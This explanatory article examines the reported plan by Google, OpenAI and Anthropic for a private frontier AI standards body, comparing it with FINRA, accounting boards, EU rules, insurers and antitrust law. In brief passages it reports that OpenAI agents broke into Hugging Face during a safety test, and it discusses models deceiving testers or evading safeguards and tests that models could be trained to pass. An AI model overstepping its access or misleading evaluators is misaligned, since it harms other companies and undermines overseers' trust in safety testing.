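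The three companies already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Its goals included safety research, standards and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). To join, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, and Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* notes that the Forum itself defined "frontier". Its members could therefore decide who else was eligible. The Authority would also have to define the term, with more at stake, because its definition could also decide whose models need testing.

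### From an essay to a plan without federal oversight

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body under federal oversight, paid for mostly by the industry. Companies would share each frontier model with it up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

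Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would initially design its tests with the companies' help, but Hassabis wanted it to learn to write secret tests of its own, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

Many of his competitors liked the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

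The companies disagreed, however, about the government's role. Amodei had argued in June for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with models kept off the market if they failed safety tests. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries as well as companies.

The Trump administration considered a version of Hassabis's plan. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same events, attributes the delay to public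 opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

If that account is right, the companies had asked for a supervisor and did not choose self-regulation to escape one. But the body they are now planning lacks the federal oversight that distinguished Hassabis's proposal from an association of competitors.

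### What the companies confirmed and what sources said

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to a technology news site. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or in early 2027.

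These people described four main tasks for the Authority:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would set rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- It would set qualifications for the people and firms that audit AI companies.

The third task could do the most to change how companies behave. If one company promises "strong" security and another promises "appropriate" security, an auditor can't easily fail either. A shared standard could specify who may copy a model's files and how companies must record each access.

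The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided who could join, and Stan reports that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unspecified.

The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive (金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026)). According to 李, the names under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest unless they gave up their other role. Barnes would advise a body that sets qualifications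 for firms like METR, and Christiano would advise on rules for OpenAI. Some of those on the list had not yet heard from the working group.

The Authority will probably be too late to set the qualifications for the first auditors, even if it opens on schedule. Under the Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September, each must hire an auditor by 31 December.

### How FINRA disciplines a stockbroker

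Hassabis and the three companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Members pay for it through fees.

If a brokerage sells risky investments to pensioners who asked for safe ones, FINRA can inspect the firm, investigate, fine it and, in a bad enough case, expel it. The law makes membership compulsory, so a firm can't resign and carry on selling. A firm that is punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete parts of them (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

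| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law | Voluntary at first, later a condition of deployment in the US | Undecided |
| Which government body supervises it? | SEC | Federal oversight, agency unspecified | None |
| What happens to a company that fails? | Fine, suspension or expulsion | In the later stage, its model stays off the US market | Not specified |

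The Authority therefore has industry backing, as FINRA does, but so far has none of the powers that make FINRA hard to ignore. Writing stricter rules would not give it all of them because, as Thomas points out, under American constitutional law a private body's rules can have the force of law only if a government agency approves them.

A supervisor also keeps a self-regulator from doing too little. Thomas thinks the members would find it easiest to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He proposes letting the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's rule is inadequate. The companies would then have a reason to write a good rule themselves.

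FINRA's record is mixed even with a supervisor. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may benefit from criticism of brokers, but it used public records, so others can check its list.

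Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from financial history that self-regulators can play a narrow part but can't replace public oversight. Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the other critics of industry self-policing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. His objection is the easiest for the three companies to meet, since they could publish the conditions under which they would support a law making the Authority's tests compulsory.

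### The accountants' club

A private body can become more independent of its founders, as happened in accounting. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in London in 1973, and for about 25 years it was "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed.

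In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Committee became the International Accounting Standards Board, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms. A foundation they did not control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of regulators from several governments has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

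Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants something similar for AI because he distrusts a federal regulator. He writes that nearly every federal agency answers to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator who blocked a favoured company's model. He thinks AI companies already have safety procedures but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check that they follow it.

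The history supports Gadinis's case for independence but complicates his case for doing without a regulator. The accountants reformed their club because the SEC withheld something they wanted. No agency has put similar pressure on the Authority. A veto shared among several governments would avoid the problem Gadinis sees with the White House, since no single president could control it, but those governments would first have to give the companies a reason to accept it.

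Good standards also don't guarantee good audits. American accounting rules were detailed and independently written, yet the auditor that Enron chose and paid approved the company's misleading accounts.

### European committees and the Code of Practice

Under the European Union's AI Act, private bodies draft technical standards and public authorities penalize violations of the law. For AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, the law sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards committees. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method works.

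Companies are heavily represented on these committees. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that 55% of the 143 people it had identified on the main AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. American standards bodies often limit any single interest to one-third of a safety committee. The comparison is a little unfair because the 55% includes rivals, and firms that buy AI as well as firms that sell it. National standards bodies also cast the formal votes on a finished text. But committee members do most of the drafting, and a small charity can rarely spare someone for years of meetings.

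The work was also slow. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the committees missed the deadline.

For general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, the EU used a quicker method. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, and published it in July 2025. Its longest chapter, on safety and security, covers the most serious risks and applies only to the most capable models. More than 20 companies signed the code within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

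The AI Act still applies to Meta's models despite its refusal to sign the Code, and from August 2026 it lets the Commission fine developers like Meta up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that refuses has to persuade the regulator some other way. The Authority could not offer companies this advantage, because a company that ignored its rules would not have to satisfy anyone else, except where state law required it.

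The Code also keeps companies' self-interest out of the drafting better than the reported plan does. Companies commented on the text, and model developers had their own meetings with the drafters, but the experts, rather than companies such as Google and OpenAI, decided what to write. Campaigners still complained that companies had too much influence.

### Certificates from insurers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has revived the fire insurers' idea. In 2025 it introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing their bookings. An auditor checks the agent's safeguards, and testers try to make it leak data or give harmful answers. A company whose agent passes can buy insurance against some of these failures.

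Insurers should be best at judging AI tests when losses happen often and leave a record. If an airline's AI agent wrongly promises $300 refunds to 2,000 customers, the airline loses $600,000 and knows exactly why. An insurer with many such clients would soon learn which tests predict these losses, much as fire insurers learned which fittings started fires.

Insurance is less suited to the catastrophes that frontier safety policies try to prevent. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an AI system causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 0.5% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to care whether the damage is $10 billion or $20 billion. It also can't learn from claims if no such disaster has happened yet. AIUC-1 could become a useful standard for business software and still give little information about whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

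### Licences for private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes that the government license private bodies to regulate AI developers. Developers could choose one of these bodies and submit to its rules. Those that complied would be protected from many lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. The government would review these bodies and could withdraw the licence of a careless one.

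This gives companies a strong reason to join without forcing them to, and competing bodies could try different kinds of tests. But developers would hire their own inspectors, as the factories in Gujarat did. A lenient body would attract more developers, so the system would depend on how quickly the government noticed and whether it was willing to act. People harmed by the misuse of a certified model would also lose a chance to sue its developer.

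A federal bill known as GAAIA would use the same kind of licences but make the audits compulsory. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own framework. Companies would then gain much less from writing vague promises. However, the text Transformer examined did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

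### Open models and the meaning of "frontier"

Some of the strongest opposition to a joint body comes from people who expect it to exclude them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to his bigger rivals controlling who writes them. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

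Hassabis wants companies to fix critical faults found after release, which is a further problem for developers of open-weight models, the kind anyone can download and run. OpenAI can fix a model by changing it on its own computers, but a developer who has published a model's files can't recall the copies. An open developer could therefore find it impossible to comply fully with a rule that OpenAI could meet at modest expense. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, compares safety rules of this kind to a drug approval process that brand-name manufacturers design so that generic drugs can't pass.

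The comparison is apt if the rule does little for safety. But an open model that could help with a biological attack would be both more dangerous and harder to regulate than a closed one, because nobody could withdraw it. A rule that is harder on open developers may therefore be justified, or it may be a result of industry capture. The test is whether experts with no stake in closed models would have written the same rule.

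Hassabis's proposal exempts models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. The body would define the frontier by benchmark scores and raise the threshold as models improve. If the threshold were 80 this year and 90 next year, an open model that scored 85 next year would escape testing, although it would be more capable than some models the body tested this year. If the body kept the threshold at 80 instead, smaller developers would gradually come under rules they did not write, and the companies already in the body would benefit.

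Thomas would start with a simpler threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training, which only a handful of models exceeded when he wrote. He acknowledges that this is a crude measure of danger, but incumbents can't easily adjust it to suit themselves. He would have the government supervisor update it, since whoever sets the threshold decides who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules.

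According to 李, Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the Authority's first evaluations, although more capable models from them might later. This would spare them the cost of evaluation for now, but they might be absent while the founders settle most of the rules. A fair arrangement would give them some board seats before the rules apply to them. Hassabis asked for open-source representatives on the board, and the companies could keep that part of his proposal without government help.

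### Can rivals agree to slow down?

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They claim the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

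The subscribers object to competitors deciding privately among themselves whether to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

There seems to be little evidence of an actual deal. Four executives publicly praised the same idea, which is different from agreeing on how much to slow down, or when. The lawsuit also cites a July statement by employees of several AI companies, apparently the one in which more than 1,200 people asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). American law generally protects firms that jointly ask for government action, as it protected the railroads in 1961. If OpenAI's rivals accepted the common limits it proposed in November, that would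 be a much clearer agreement.

Good intentions might not protect such an agreement under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would be unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A slowdown to prevent catastrophe has a more serious purpose, but the companies' lawyers would have to explain why the Court's reasoning did not apply.

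Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because safety work varies in how much it restricts competition. Two companies that share a method for detecting deception are unlikely to harm their customers, but an agreement not to release a better model before June would limit what customers can buy. Lawfare published an argument that legal uncertainty discourages even the sharing of safety methods, since careful lawyers may advise against any meeting between competitors.

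The Authority would fall somewhere between the two. Since *Allied Tube*, companies can't count on antitrust immunity when they write rules through a private body. A body run by three dominant companies would be vulnerable to an antitrust suit if, for example, its test kept Cohere's model out of government contracts. The 2004 law that spares standards bodies triple damages might not help, because it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures and a right of appeal.

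Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which can exempt some voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust liability. The companies could then form an early version of the body, and CAISI would approve its testing guidelines, which would restore some of the missing supervision. A broad waiver without supervision would be much worse for smaller companies, which would lose the threat of antitrust suits that helped Carlon and Hydrolevel. Any waiver should cover shared tests and incident reports but leave companies liable for rules about who may sell what.

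### Who votes and who pays

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If all 10 industry governors vote together, they still need two public governors to win. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also wants a majority of independent members on the board of his proposed AI watchdog, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But the founders could choose friendly "independents", so how the board fills its seats matters as much as how many are reserved for independents.

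Thomas would require each new independent governor to win a majority of both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. On a board like FINRA's, five of the 10 industry governors could block a candidate. This would keep out people the industry considers ignorant or hostile, but it might also keep out the toughest qualified candidates. The accountants' arrangement, in which public regulators hold the veto, reduces that risk. The Authority's first board has no existing independent governors to vote on candidates, and no law provides for their appointment, so the three companies will pick their own overseers unless they ask someone else to choose.

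Funding creates a similar difficulty. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million a year before the Authority bought any computing time. If three companies split that equally, each could remove a third of the budget by leaving. Thomas proposes a charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. However, Google is a large supplier of computing power as well as a developer, and a compulsory charge would need a law.

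### Who can leave, and how anyone would know it failed

A company can leave a voluntary scheme when it expects a bad result, or it could look for an easier standard elsewhere, as timber companies did. OpenAI already supports a second effort, Appia, which is meant to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems (OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). The two bodies may complement each other, but a company could also choose whichever suited it better.

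Large buyers could give developers a financial reason to stay in a joint standards body. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that comply with CAISI-approved standards. Such a rule would matter most to companies with large government contracts and least to foreign developers that give their models away.

Some failures would be obvious to outsiders. During a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI would have struggled to keep the incident secret for long because it affected another company. But if a model misled the researchers testing it, and they noticed only months later, people outside the company might never find out.

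The Authority's planned rules on incident reports could help, but only if outsiders read the reports. SLCG was able to criticise FINRA because complaints against brokers are public. The Authority could publish its incident reports with dangerous technical details removed. It could also publish the number of models it had tested, delayed and failed. Underwriters Laboratories turned down many products in its early decades. If the Authority passed every model for several years, outsiders would need to see its tests to know whether the models were safe or the tests were too easy.
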